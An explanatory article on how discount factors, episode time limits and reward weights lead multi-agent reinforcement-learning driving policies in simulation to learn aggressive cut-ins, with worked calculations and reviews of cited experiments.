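# Short-term rewards and aggressive manoeuvres in multi-agent driving policies

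## How driving policies learn among other learning drivers

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Research on using this method for driving has grown quickly over the past decade, much of it on lane changes, merges and junctions, where a car has to deal with other traffic. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at once on the same road, and each one's results depend on what the others do.

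Policies trained this way sometimes drive aggressively, pushing into short gaps and forcing the driver behind to brake. Almost all the evidence on why this happens concerns simulated cars. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that most studies ran in low-cost simulators set up for a single task, though they mention a few lane-change policies that later ran on real roads.

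### One car on a three-lane road

A simulated car is in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, stuck behind a lorry at 22 metres per second (about 80 km/h). Once a second, the car can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes, such as its own speed and the positions of nearby vehicles, into one of these choices. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network. After each choice, the simulator returns a single number called the reward. An episode is one run from the start to a crash or a time limit.

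The small open-source simulator highway-env provides realistic values for the example. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, its default task has four lanes, 50 other vehicles, one decision per second and episodes of 40 seconds. At each step, the car earns up to 0.4 for speed (rising linearly from 0 at 20 m/s to 0.4 at 30 m/s) and up to 0.1 for keeping right, and it loses 1 for a collision. On the three-lane road, before any rescaling, staying behind the lorry earns 0.13 a second, made up of 0.08 for speed and 0.05 for being in the middle lane. Overtaking on the left at 28 m/s earns 0.32 a second.

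Training does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is weighted at about 35%, and with one decision a second the policy's effective horizon is roughly ten seconds. Over a full episode, staying behind the lorry yields a return of about 1.28 and overtaking yields about 3.15, if the car reaches its new speed at once and hits nobody. Neither return depends on whether a driver in the left lane had to brake.

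The network starts out choosing actions more or less at random. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts its weights so that choices with a better return than expected become more likely. In many systems a second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from any given situation. The critic can also keep the policy from learning to act as if driving ended at the time limit. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies for eventual use in the Estonian city of Tartu in episodes of only 20 to 40 seconds. To solve this problem, they added the critic's estimate of later reward to the final moment of each episode.

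### Adding other learners

When several cars on the road are learning, the single-car model becomes a Markov game, which Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) define in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. At each step the road is in some state s, and driver i sees only part of it and picks an action aᵢ. The next state and each driver's reward, rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N), depend on the actions of all N drivers. Each driver maximises its own expected return, which depends on every driver's policy, including the policies that are still changing.

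The simplest way to train in this setting is to have each car learn as though it were the only learner, treating the rest of the traffic as part of its environment. These independent learners often share one set of network weights. For example, sample code in the Farama Foundation's *The Multi-Agent setting* passes each car's view through the same model and updates that model with every car's experience. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), independent learners can be surprisingly strong baselines, especially when they share weights and play symmetric roles. Cars on a motorway mostly play symmetric roles.

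A second approach gives the learners more information during training than they will have on the road. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the critic, which is needed only during training, receives the whole state and every driver's action, while the policy receives only what its own car could observe. The extra information steadies learning because the critic can attribute a sudden drop in return to the car that braked ahead rather than to chance. However, it does not make a policy account for its effects on other drivers unless the reward includes them. Without that change to the reward, when a car cuts in and the follower brakes hard, the critic receives this information but still estimates only the return of the car that cut in.

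In self-play, a driving policy trains in traffic controlled by copies or earlier versions of itself. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that this raises the difficulty automatically, without anyone designing the lessons, because better policies produce more competent traffic and therefore harder interactions. Self-play succeeded in Go and the video game Dota before researchers applied it to driving. Simulation allows enormous amounts of practice. Sisask and colleagues placed 32 vehicles at a time in a 200-metre square of a map of Tartu, and one of their two networks accumulated 630 years of driving within ten days on a single graphics processor.

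### Why dense traffic is hard

Changing lanes in dense traffic, unlike on an empty road, requires another driver's cooperation. Suppose the cars in the target lane travel at 25 m/s and keep 1.5 seconds apart, which is 37.5 metres. A five-metre car that merges halfway between two of them leaves about 16 metres, or 0.65 seconds, in front and behind. The car behind can restore its distance only by slowing down. A policy that merges only when no other car has to make room may therefore miss its exit.

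The two drivers have to settle who goes first, and the rewards alone often fail to settle it. Either driver can go while the other yields, and both outcomes are stable because neither driver gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call each outcome a Nash equilibrium, and which one a group of learners reaches can depend on accidents of training. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line, timed so that they would collide if both kept their speed. None collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the yield lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter, so the cars had found a convention that worked among themselves but had little to do with the law.

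The other difficulty is non-stationarity, meaning that the other drivers' behaviour changes as they learn. Early in training they drive badly, and forcing a way into a gap mostly ends in a crash. Later they learn to avoid crashes by braking when somebody pulls in front of them, so the same manoeuvre succeeds and becomes worthwhile, even though the reward and the road have not changed. This sequence is plausible rather than documented, but there is some evidence for its parts. Sisask and colleagues varied how much each simulated driver lost in a collision. Drivers from the most careless tenth were involved in 49% of collisions, although chance would put one in only about a fifth of pairs. How much the other driver cared about collisions made little difference.

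### What counts as aggressive

An aggressive manoeuvre forces another road user to brake or swerve, or leaves less than a stated safety margin. The most common kind in this literature is the cut-in, a lane change into a gap so short that the driver behind must slow down. Almost any lane change in dense traffic leaves another driver with slightly less room, so the definition needs a measurement and a threshold, and studies differ on both.

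The accepted gap is the distance, or the time, between the two cars that the lane-changer moves between. Simulators log it easily, but it ignores relative speed. Merging 20 metres ahead of another car is tight if both are travelling at the same speed, but an emergency if the rear car is closing at 10 m/s. Time-to-collision, the seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their speed and course, accounts for this by dividing the distance by the closing speed, which gives two seconds in the emergency. When the speeds match, however, it has no finite value, so a car three metres ahead of another is rated perfectly safe at 110 km/h until the front car brakes.

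Braking forced on the follower comes closest to what people mean by cutting in. It also has a precise form in a well-known lane-change rule called MOBIL, which the ordinary traffic in highway-env obeys. As the Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page gives it, a car may change lanes only if

ãₙ ≥ −b_safe,

where ãₙ is the new follower's acceleration after the change and b_safe is the hardest braking the rule allows a car to impose, typically about 4 m/s². A further condition weighs the car's own gain in acceleration against the losses of the drivers behind, multiplied by a "politeness" coefficient p. If a change gains the car 1 m/s² and costs the new follower 3, it goes ahead at p = 0 and does not at p = 0.5. The learning car in the same simulator is under no such rule.

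Measuring forced braking misses cases where the follower swerves into another lane instead of slowing. Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* that this reaction has been studied far less than yielding. The measure also depends on how the follower drives. In highway-env, the follower uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the rate at which the gap is closing. Suppose a follower is travelling at 25 m/s with a target speed of 30 m/s, and a car pulls in 30 metres ahead, also at 25 m/s. With the simulator's default settings, the formula gives braking of about 6 m/s², while many human drivers would barely ease off the accelerator. Counts of "hard braking events" from different simulators are therefore comparable only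 if the followers obey the same formula.

Two further measures, jerk and lane changes per kilometre, are less informative about how a car affects other people. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, tracks comfort inside the car. Rahmani and colleagues give 4 m/s³ as a typical limit, and a smooth cut-in stays within it. Lane changes per kilometre counts a move into an empty lane the same as a cut-in, and a tailgater that never leaves its lane scores zero. A study that reports only these two measures shows very little about aggression. Time-to-collision and the follower's braking are a much better pair, because each covers some of what the other misses.

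### Where the experiments take place

The simulator determines what the surrounding cars can do, and therefore what a policy can learn to exploit. Five simulators come up repeatedly, and the descriptions below draw on the survey by Rahmani and colleagues.

| Simulator | What it models | How the other cars usually drive | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| highway-env | Simple synthetic roads | Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL | Quick trials of learning algorithms |
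| SUMO with Flow | Whole road networks; Flow adds reinforcement learning to SUMO | Car-following formulas | Effects of a few automated cars on traffic flow |
| MetaDrive | Computer-generated roads and roads from recorded data | Intelligent Driver Model, or replay of recordings | Testing policies on unfamiliar roads |
| CARLA | Three-dimensional towns with cameras and lidar | Rule-based autopilot | Driving from sensor input |
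| nuPlan | 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities | Intelligent Driver Model, replay, or a learned model | Scoring planners against a common benchmark |

Replay is a somewhat unreliable way to study aggression. Recorded cars follow their recorded paths whatever happens around them, so they can't brake for a cut-in, and the manoeuvre either causes a collision or has no visible effect. Formula-driven cars have the opposite weakness, since they always react, and always in the same way. Large-scale self-play has mostly moved to faster simulators such as GPUDrive, which runs more than a million steps a second, and PufferDrive, which Sisask and colleagues used.

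### Three meanings of overfitting

In statistics, a model overfits when it matches its training data closely but does badly on new data. In writing on driving policies, the term refers more loosely to three separate failures, each of which shows up in a different test.

Short-term overfitting means learning behaviour that scores well on near-term reward but does worse on the longer-run goal the reward was meant to serve. For example, a car might gain three seconds by cutting in, then lose ten in the congestion it helped to cause. Evaluating the same drive over a longer period exposes the problem without new data. "Overfitting" is a loose word for this, since the policy may be maximising exactly the return it was trained on.

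Partner overfitting means learning behaviour that works only with the particular drivers met in training. One can test for it by keeping the road the same and changing the drivers. Self-play makes the problem more likely, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that maximise reward while driving with each other may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

The third failure is overfitting to the maps or traffic densities used in training. Researchers can test for it by keeping the same drivers and changing the road or the number of cars, but they often change everything together. When Sisask and colleagues moved their policies from Tartu to CARLA, the car became blocked in 17% of scenarios, and they describe two situations. In one, the car tried to pass the vehicle in front, met an oncoming car, and both braked and stayed there. In the other, it stopped partway round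 a tight turn with room to spare, perhaps because it had never trained on turns like that. The standoff seems to come from the change of drivers and the stop on the turn from the change of roads, but the car's handling had also changed. Because all three changed at once, these explanations are guesses.

### Four candidate causes

Unfamiliar roads can make a policy fail in many ways, including by driving too timidly. Four other faults lead more directly to cutting in. With a short reward horizon, the seconds gained count towards the policy's reward, but the trouble that follows barely does. If the reward terms are badly balanced, speed can outweigh the risk of a crash even when the horizon is long. A reward that ignores effects on other drivers can favour cutting in even with a long horizon and an adequate crash penalty, because only the car behind is worse off. Partner overfitting produces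 a policy that cuts in because the drivers it trained with always gave way.

From a recording of a single lane change, an experimenter cannot tell which of these explanations is correct. Testing them requires changing one of the following while holding the rest fixed: the discount factor, the weights on speed and collisions, the weight on other drivers' rewards (which researchers often express as an angle called social value orientation), or the other drivers in the training traffic.

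## How a short reward horizon makes a forced lane change pay

A cut-in increases speed immediately, but its drawbacks come later. Two policies with the same reward on the same road can therefore learn opposite responses to the same gap if their discount factors γ differ.

### From a discount factor to seconds

Over an endless drive, the weights that discounting gives to successive rewards add up to

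1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 the sum is 10, so a steady reward that goes on for ever is worth the same as ten undiscounted steps of it. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, note that some search algorithms use 1/(1 − γ) directly as the number of steps to search ahead. Multiplying by the step length Δt converts it to seconds:

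effective horizon = Δt/(1 − γ).

Rewards do not vanish at the horizon: one that lies three horizons away still counts for about 5% of its face value.

The horizon in seconds depends on the step length as much as on γ. With γ = 0.996, a policy that makes ten decisions a second has a horizon of 0.1/0.004 = 25 seconds, while one that makes a decision every two seconds has a horizon of 500 seconds. Making decisions ten times as often without changing γ cuts the horizon to a tenth. To keep it roughly fixed, a designer has to adjust γ as well. For example, γ = 0.9 at one decision a second corresponds to about 0.9895 at ten a second.

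Readers of driving papers often cannot convert the discount factor into a horizon in seconds. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined ten papers closely and found only one that fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode. They got the missing details by writing to the authors. For one policy with γ = 0.99, even the first author did not know how many seconds a simulator frame represented.

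The table below covers eight of those ten papers and adds two other policies. One is the example policy in the Farama Foundation's *Getting Started*, trained on a faster version of highway-env's motorway task. According to EnvPool, a library for running many simulators in parallel, each episode of that version lasts 30 decisions. The other policy, from *A Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Automated Lane Change Maneuvers* (2018), learned from about 5,000 simulated lane changes.

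| Simulated task | Step | γ | Effective horizon | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane changes (2018 paper) | 0.1 s | 0.9 | 1 s | 1 km of road |
| Town driving from camera images | 0.1 s | 0.9 | 1 s | Time to drive the route at 10 km/h |
| Racing video game | 0.033 s | 0.99 | 3.3 s | None |
| highway-env's documented example | 1 s | 0.8 | 5 s | 30 s |
| Town driving with traffic lights | 0.1 s | 0.99 | 10 s | None |
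| Crossing junctions, some with blocked views | 0.2 s | 0.99 | 20 s | 20 s or 60 s |
| Town driving, each action held for four frames | 0.4 s | 0.99 | 40 s | 50 s |
| Town driving, high-level decisions only | About 1 s | 0.99 | About 100 s | Time to drive the route at 10 km/h |
| Motorway lane changes (reviewed by Knox and colleagues) | 2 s | 0.99 | 200 s | None |
| Driving through a crowd | 0.1 s | 1 | The whole drive | 120 s |

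Six of these policies share γ = 0.99, but their horizons range from 3.3 to 200 seconds. The horizons of the two motorway lane-change policies differ by a factor of 200. In the policy with the one-second horizon, a reward five seconds away counts for half a percent of its undiscounted value, so almost nothing that happens after the lane change can influence the decision to make it.

### A cut-in that costs the driver who makes it

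Suppose a car makes one decision a second and its reward is its speed in metres per second. It can stay in its lane or cut into the next one. Cutting in makes it 2 m/s faster for five seconds. Then a queue forms in the new lane, and for the next 20 seconds the car travels 1 m/s slower than it would have in its old lane. It gains 10 metres and then loses 20, so it ends up 10 metres further back than if it had stayed in its lane.

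Compared with staying, the discounted value of the cut-in is

V = 2(1 + γ + … + γ⁴) − (γ⁵ + γ⁶ + … + γ²⁴).

| γ | Effective horizon | Early gain | Later loss | Value of cutting in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 s | 6.7 | 1.6 | +5.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 s | 8.2 | 5.2 | +3.0 |
| 0.942 | 17 s | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 s | 9.8 | 17.3 | −7.5 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The early gain hardly changes from row to row, but the later loss shrinks from 20 to 1.6 as the horizon gets shorter. The result at γ = 0.9 is the simplest form of short-term overfitting, in which training strengthens a manoeuvre that makes the car slower overall, even though the learning algorithm is working correctly.

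The sign of the cut-in's value also depends on the decision rate. With γ = 0.99, the value is −7.5 at one decision a second, but about +2.7 if the same car makes ten decisions a second and collects a tenth of the reward at each. At the faster rate, the car rejects the cut-in only if γ exceeds about 0.994.

The 17-second threshold depends on the invented durations. If every phase lasts twice as long, the threshold doubles to about 34 seconds. If the new lane queues only 60% of the time, and the two lanes otherwise run at the same speed after the first five seconds, the cut-in still loses two metres on average, but the policy needs a horizon of about 68 seconds before the discounted sum turns negative. If the queue lasts eight seconds instead of 20, the car gains distance overall and the discounted sum is positive at every γ. The formula leaves out the driver behind, so a longer horizon can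 discourage only the cut-ins that lose distance for the car that makes them.

### Why a short horizon makes crashes cheap

A policy that crashes receives the collision penalty and loses all the reward it would have earned by driving on. Discounting shrinks the value of that lost reward. In highway-env, a car overtaking at 28 m/s earns 0.32 a second before rescaling. If the drive has no time limit, its discounted future reward is 0.32/(1 − γ), which is 1.6 at γ = 0.8 and 32 at γ = 0.99. The collision penalty is 1 in both cases.

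A shorter reward horizon raises the crash risk a policy will accept for a small gain. Suppose a gap offers the car an extra 2 m/s for five seconds, with no queue afterwards, and some chance of an immediate crash. At γ = 0.8, taking the gap raises the expected return if the crash risk is below about 9%. At γ = 0.99, the limit is about 1.2%. Both limits are far too high for a real road, but under the same reward, the limit is roughly eight times as high with the shorter horizon.

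A toy problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same point with overtaking. A car sits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each turn it can wait, which moves it forward one place half the time, or overtake, which moves it forward one place 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a collision with oncoming traffic. It earns a reward only by reaching the exit. With unlimited time and a discount factor of γ, the value of each place is the value of the next place multiplied by 0.5γ/(1 − 0.5γ) if the car waits, or by 0.8γ/(1 − 0.1γ) if it overtakes. The two are equal at γ = 6/7, or about 0.857. Above that value the best policy always waits and always reaches the exit, while below it the best policy overtakes at every place and reaches the exit 35% of the time. With the discount factor of 0.8 used in highway-env's example,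 the best policy here would be to overtake.

Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) use this kind of reasoning in *MILER* to justify removing discounting altogether. They trained an off-road driving policy in simulation with γ = 1 to "prevent hasty agent behavior", arguing that the policy has less reason to take risks when it has unlimited time to collect reward. Their two test vehicles then drove 17.3 km on a real track without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h. However, the drives involved no traffic, and the argument about haste is their reason for choosing γ = 1 rather than the result of a comparison.

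The argument also assumes that continuing to drive earns positive reward. Some reward functions subtract a little at every step to encourage speed, so a crash has the unintended benefit of ending the subtractions. The crowd-driving policy in the table loses 1 point a second this way, but it avoids the problem because it loses 1,500 points for hitting something at just 1 m/s.

### Episodes that end too early

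A high γ does not help if the training data stop before the cost arrives. Simulated drives usually end at a time limit so that training can restart from a fresh situation, and Pardo and colleagues describe a common mistake in handling that moment. The critic learns by moving its estimate of future return in each situation towards a target:

y = r + γv(s′),

where r is the latest reward and v(s′) is the critic's own estimate for the next situation. When a drive truly ends, as in a crash, nothing follows and the target is just r. The mistake is to use r alone at time limits too, as if the road stopped there.

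Suppose the drive in the worked example ends five seconds after the cut-in, with γ = 0.99. The recorded return is then +9.8 instead of −7.5. Pardo and colleagues correct this with partial-episode bootstrapping, which keeps v(s′) in the target whenever a drive ends only because time ran out. In the example, an accurate critic would estimate the return from the remaining 20 seconds as −18.2. Discounted by five steps, that is −17.3, which brings the total back to −7.5.

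The error affects decisions made well before the last five seconds of an episode. Suppose that chances to cut in are spread evenly over each episode, and that the policy learns from complete recorded returns but cannot observe the time remaining. Even with no discounting, the average recorded value of a cut-in is about −3 in 40-second episodes, compared with a true value of −10. In 20-second episodes the average is +3, so the policy would learn to cut in.

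Letting the policy observe the time remaining would be the wrong remedy here. Pardo and colleagues recommend it for tasks that end at a fixed time. In their experiments, a simulated one-legged robot that could observe the time remaining learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, since it had no later reward to lose by falling. A car given the same information would have the same reason to lunge into a gap in the last seconds of an episode. With partial-episode bootstrapping, a robot trained in episodes of 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps.

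Sisask and colleagues used this remedy in Tartu, but it is unclear how common it is elsewhere in driving research. Three of the papers in the table list running out of time, along with collisions, as an event that ends a drive. Knox and colleagues rarely had the information to check whether authors handled time limits correctly, but they suspect that most did. The crowd-driving policy instead left any drive that reached the limit out of the critic's training, which Knox and colleagues point out makes the critic somewhat optimistic.

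Ending a run early can also reduce reckless lane changes if the designer sets the ending for that purpose. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026), each simulated car has a goal position on the motorway. A car that draws level with its goal in the wrong lane could reach the goal only by swerving across. The simulator ends the car's run at that point, so the car cannot earn any reward from a last-moment lane change.

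### Short advantage estimates

Updating the policy from the critic's estimates can also make it short-sighted. Many driving policies learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that the action turned out better than the critic predicted. PPO estimates the advantage by combining some recorded rewards with the critic's estimate of the rewards that follow. A parameter λ sets the balance between the two, and the influence of later events is multiplied by γλ at each step. With γ = 0.99 and the common setting λ = 0.95, most of the weight falls within about 17 steps. At ten decisions a second this is 1.7 seconds, although the effective horizon set by γ is ten seconds.

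A low λ is less harmful than a low γ because it leaves the goal of training unchanged. If the critic has learned that the new lane tends to queue, its value estimate falls as soon as the car moves over, so even a very short advantage estimate includes the lost reward. Otherwise, the advantage estimate includes only the extra speed. The danger is therefore greatest early in training and in rare situations. Relying less on the critic requires longer stretches of recorded driving, which Steinecker and colleagues mention as one drawback of training without a discount. They also gave their policy the remaining distance to its destination so that the critic could estimate the remaining reward.

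*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a small test of how far a value estimate can replace planning ahead. Its planner adds the rewards for the next few steps to a learned estimate of the rewards after them. In a navigation task without traffic, planning five steps ahead did much better than planning one step ahead, but planning nine steps ahead did no better than five. The estimate made plans longer than five steps unnecessary, but it could not fully make up for planning only one step ahead.

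### Experiments that vary the horizon

No published experiment appears to have changed only a driving policy's horizon and reported the effect on lane changes or collisions. The link between a short horizon and cutting in therefore rests on arithmetic like that above and a few experiments that come close to this test.

The closest is by Xu, Chen and Wang (2023), in *DRNet*. Their simulated car drove on a three-lane motorway, with sparse traffic on the left and dense traffic on the right, and chose between keeping its speed, accelerating, braking and changing lanes to either side. They trained it with seven values of γ and five sizes of replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the network learns. Their score multiplies average speed by the share of test episodes without a collision and divides the result by the average number of lane changes. These are the scores for the buffer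 size that worked best:

| γ | Horizon in decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 5 | 0.94 |
| 0.84 | 6 | 0.92 |
| 0.87 | 8 | 1.14 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.34 |
| 0.93 | 14 | 1.58 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.85 |

The highest score came at γ = 0.93 for all five buffer sizes, so a fluke is unlikely. The size of the differences is less certain, because Xu and colleagues report a score of 1.82 instead of 1.58 for the same configuration in a second experiment, on network size. That gap is as large as the one between γ = 0.90 and γ = 0.93.

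The main problem is that the score does not isolate aggression. It rises from 0.94 to 1.58 and falls back to 0.85, but a fall could mean slower driving, more crashes or more lane changes, and Xu and colleagues do not separate these by γ. A harmless move into an empty lane also lowers the score by the same amount as a cut-in. Their system also blocks any action that a set of safety rules marks as dangerous, whatever γ is, so it suppresses the aggressive manoeuvres that a short horizon might encourage. In one test scene, a baseline policy without this filter pulled out close in front of a car in the left lane, while the filtered policy stayed where it was.

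The comparison may not isolate the horizon either. The formula for how often the car acted at random during training also contains a γ. If it is the same γ, random exploration lasted about 20 times as long at 0.99 as at 0.81, which could explain part of the poor result at the top of the range. The car also observed only 20 metres of road ahead, which it would cover in 0.8 seconds at 25 m/s. With that view, a policy can learn how often the left lane queues, but it can't detect whether there is a queue ahead now, whatever the value of γ.

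*HumanLight* (2023) varied γ for traffic-light controllers rather than cars. A controller with γ = 0, which considers only the immediate reward, still fluctuated between good and bad results after 200 training episodes. In light traffic, γ = 0.6 and γ = 0.9 did equally well. This fits the idea that the horizon matters most on crowded roads, where one decision affects the next, but controlling a traffic light does not involve cutting into gaps between cars.

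A better experiment would be easy to run. It would train the same policy in dense traffic at several values of γ, keeping the reward, exploration schedule and other drivers fixed, and count forced braking, collisions and distance covered over a minute or more.

### Raising γ and the problem of noise

The obvious remedy is to raise γ until the horizon covers the consequences that matter. The main drawback is that a longer horizon makes the return noisier. The return after a cut-in then includes rewards from the whole next minute, most of which have nothing to do with the cut-in, so the learning algorithm needs many more examples to isolate the effect of that one decision.

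Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examine this problem in a double merge, where two streams of traffic meet and some cars from each side have to cross to the other. The merge area is 100 metres long, and the car starts preparing 300 metres before it. At 16 m/s the episode takes 25 seconds, or about 250 decisions at ten a second. Their method estimates how to change the policy by multiplying the episode's total reward by a sum of 250 terms, one for each decision. A successful merge therefore credits every decision, including the irrelevant ones, and the variance of the estimate grows with the number of decisions.

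Rare crashes make the noise much worse. Suppose a crash has probability p and carries a penalty of r, while every other outcome scores between −1 and 1. For crashes to influence the average noticeably, r has to be much larger than 1/p. The variance of the reward is then roughly pr², which is larger than r. If the aim is one crash in a billion episodes, the penalty has to exceed a billion, and it would occur in training only about once in a billion episodes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a reward alone cannot guarantee safety and that hard limits have to come from outside the learning process.

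### Deciding over whole manoeuvres

Their solution splits the policy in two. The learned part chooses what they call desires, which are a target speed, a position across the road in steps of half a lane, and a label for every nearby vehicle marking whether to give way to it, take way from it or keep a distance. A conventional, non-learning planner then finds the path for the next second that best fits these desires. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to where another vehicle will be at about the same time.

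The learned part is a chain of small decisions, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an option graph. The first decision is whether the car is already in the merge area or still preparing for it, and the second is whether to change lanes. If the decision is to change, the car can go, stay for now, or push by moving onto the lane marking. It then chooses whether to speed up or slow down, and finally labels the other vehicles one by one.

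With this structure, each part of the policy learns from a sequence about a tenth as long. Once the car has committed to a lane change, the algorithm can judge the labels over two or three seconds, which is 20 to 30 decisions instead of 250. The algorithm still has to judge the choice to change lanes over the full 25 seconds, but the car can make that choice once a second, which gives about 25 decisions.

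In the worked example, the slower upper level would have to make the decision to cut in, because a lower level that considers only three seconds would account for the extra speed but not the queue. The result also depends on how the designer applies γ. If each manoeuvre counts as one step, five-second manoeuvres at γ = 0.9 have a horizon of 50 seconds, and the cut-in's value drops from +3.0 to about −5.5. If the designer discounts by elapsed seconds, the horizon stays at ten seconds and the cut-in's value stays positive, so the longer decisions reduce noise without making the policy less short-sighted.

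The evidence for the whole design is thin. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained it in simulation, starting from human driving data, then divided the simulated cars into two groups that took turns learning against each other for ten rounds. They present the result as a demonstration, which used proprietary software and included no comparison with other methods. Their reward also counted the comfort of the other vehicles, so considerate merging cannot be attributed to the option graph alone. The hard limits also do not rule out aggressive manoeuvres. To take way, the car aims to reach the point where the two paths cross at least half a second before the other vehicle. At 16 m/s, half a second is eight metres, which is close enough to make many drivers brake.

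*Single-step Options for Adversary Driving* (2019) uses a simpler version of the idea. Its lane-changing policy has five actions: accelerate, brake, do nothing, move right, or hand the decision to a conventional planning method. The policy still has to learn when to use the planner, but it no longer has to learn a complete lane change one small action at a time. Reward shaping can also make long horizons easier to learn by moving some of the credit for distant results closer to the decision.

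### When a shorter horizon learns better

A low γ can also improve a policy's long-run performance. Jiang and colleagues distinguish γ_eval, the discount factor that defines good performance, from the one the algorithm uses to find a policy. With a perfect model of the world, the two should match. But they show that when the algorithm has to estimate the model from limited data, planning with a lower γ can produce a policy that does better even when judged by γ_eval.

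Fewer policies can be optimal when γ is low. At γ = 0, the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every situation, regardless of what happens next, so only one policy can be optimal if there are no ties. As γ rises, the best choice depends on more predictions about the future, and more policies could be optimal. In a world with ten situations and two actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With so many candidates and little data, the planner is likely to pick one that looks good because of errors in its model.

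Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound. With high probability, the loss from planning with γ in place of γ_eval is at most

(γ_eval − γ)R/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²)·√(log(2SAΠ/δ)/2n).

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, n is the number of samples of each action in each situation, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term bounds the loss from short-sightedness and falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second bounds the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows quickly with γ, since the factor in front of the square root is 100 times larger at 0.99 than at 0.9, and it shrinks as n increases. The bound is too loose for choosing a value of γ. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90R, while the most any policy can lose is 100R.

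Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions per situation, and planned from 5 to 50 short recordings of random behaviour. The best γ was on average well below the true value of 0.99, and it rose with the number of recordings. They also chose γ by cross-validation, planning on part of the data and testing the resulting policy on the rest. This came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data.

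Later work extends the result beyond planning with an estimated model. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove that for several common learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a penalty that restrains the value estimates. How much this helps depends on the amount of data and how it was collected. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for policies that learn only from recordings, where a lower γ works better if the dataset is small or has poor coverage.

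Planners that simulate the future step by step face a related trade-off, because prediction errors accumulate with each step. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning length in four simulated control tasks and found the best results at 6 to 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9% to 86% worse than at the method's usual setting of six. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, apply the same reasoning to traffic. Their system predicts what nearby vehicles will do and looks fewer steps ahead when its predictions become uncertain. Shortening the prediction does not change γ, so the policy can still have a long reward horizon.

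These results weaken the case for setting γ as high as possible, but they apply less to driving simulators than to small datasets. A simulator can produce hundreds of years of practice, which removes most of the shortage of data that a low γ compensates for. In traffic, a low γ also introduces an error that always favours the cut-in, because the gain from a cut-in comes before the harm. This error does not average out over many lane changes.

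A practical compromise is to tune the training γ but judge the result over a fixed long period, for example by how far the car travels and how much it makes others brake in two minutes. Comparing policies by discounted return would hide the problem, because a policy trained at γ = 0.9 can score very well when the test also uses γ = 0.9. The peak at 0.93 in Xu and colleagues' experiment may be due to limited data, since their car trained for only 200 episodes of about 8 km each, or roughly 1,600 km in total. If so, the best γ should rise with longer training.

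## How speed and crash rewards produce aggressive driving

Even a policy with an unlimited horizon will cut in if its reward gives speed enough weight relative to crashes. Most driving rewards, as Li and colleagues note, are weighted sums with separate terms for speed, collisions, comfort and other aims. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them leaves the best policy unchanged. These ratios therefore determine how much crash risk is worth taking to save a given amount of time, whether or not the designer has worked this out.

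### The price of a crash in seconds

Among the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined is one for a simulated motorway policy. At each step the car receives

r = (v − 40)/40 + 0.5O − 0.25L − 10C,

where v is its speed in km/h, between 40 and 80. O, L and C equal 1 in a step when the car overtakes, changes lane or collides, and 0 otherwise. At 80 km/h the car earns 1 a step, so the crash penalty is worth ten steps at top speed. The lane-change charge, a form of reward shaping, takes back half the bonus for an overtaking manoeuvre that needs one lane change. There is no comfort term, and no term depends on whether the driver behind has to brake.

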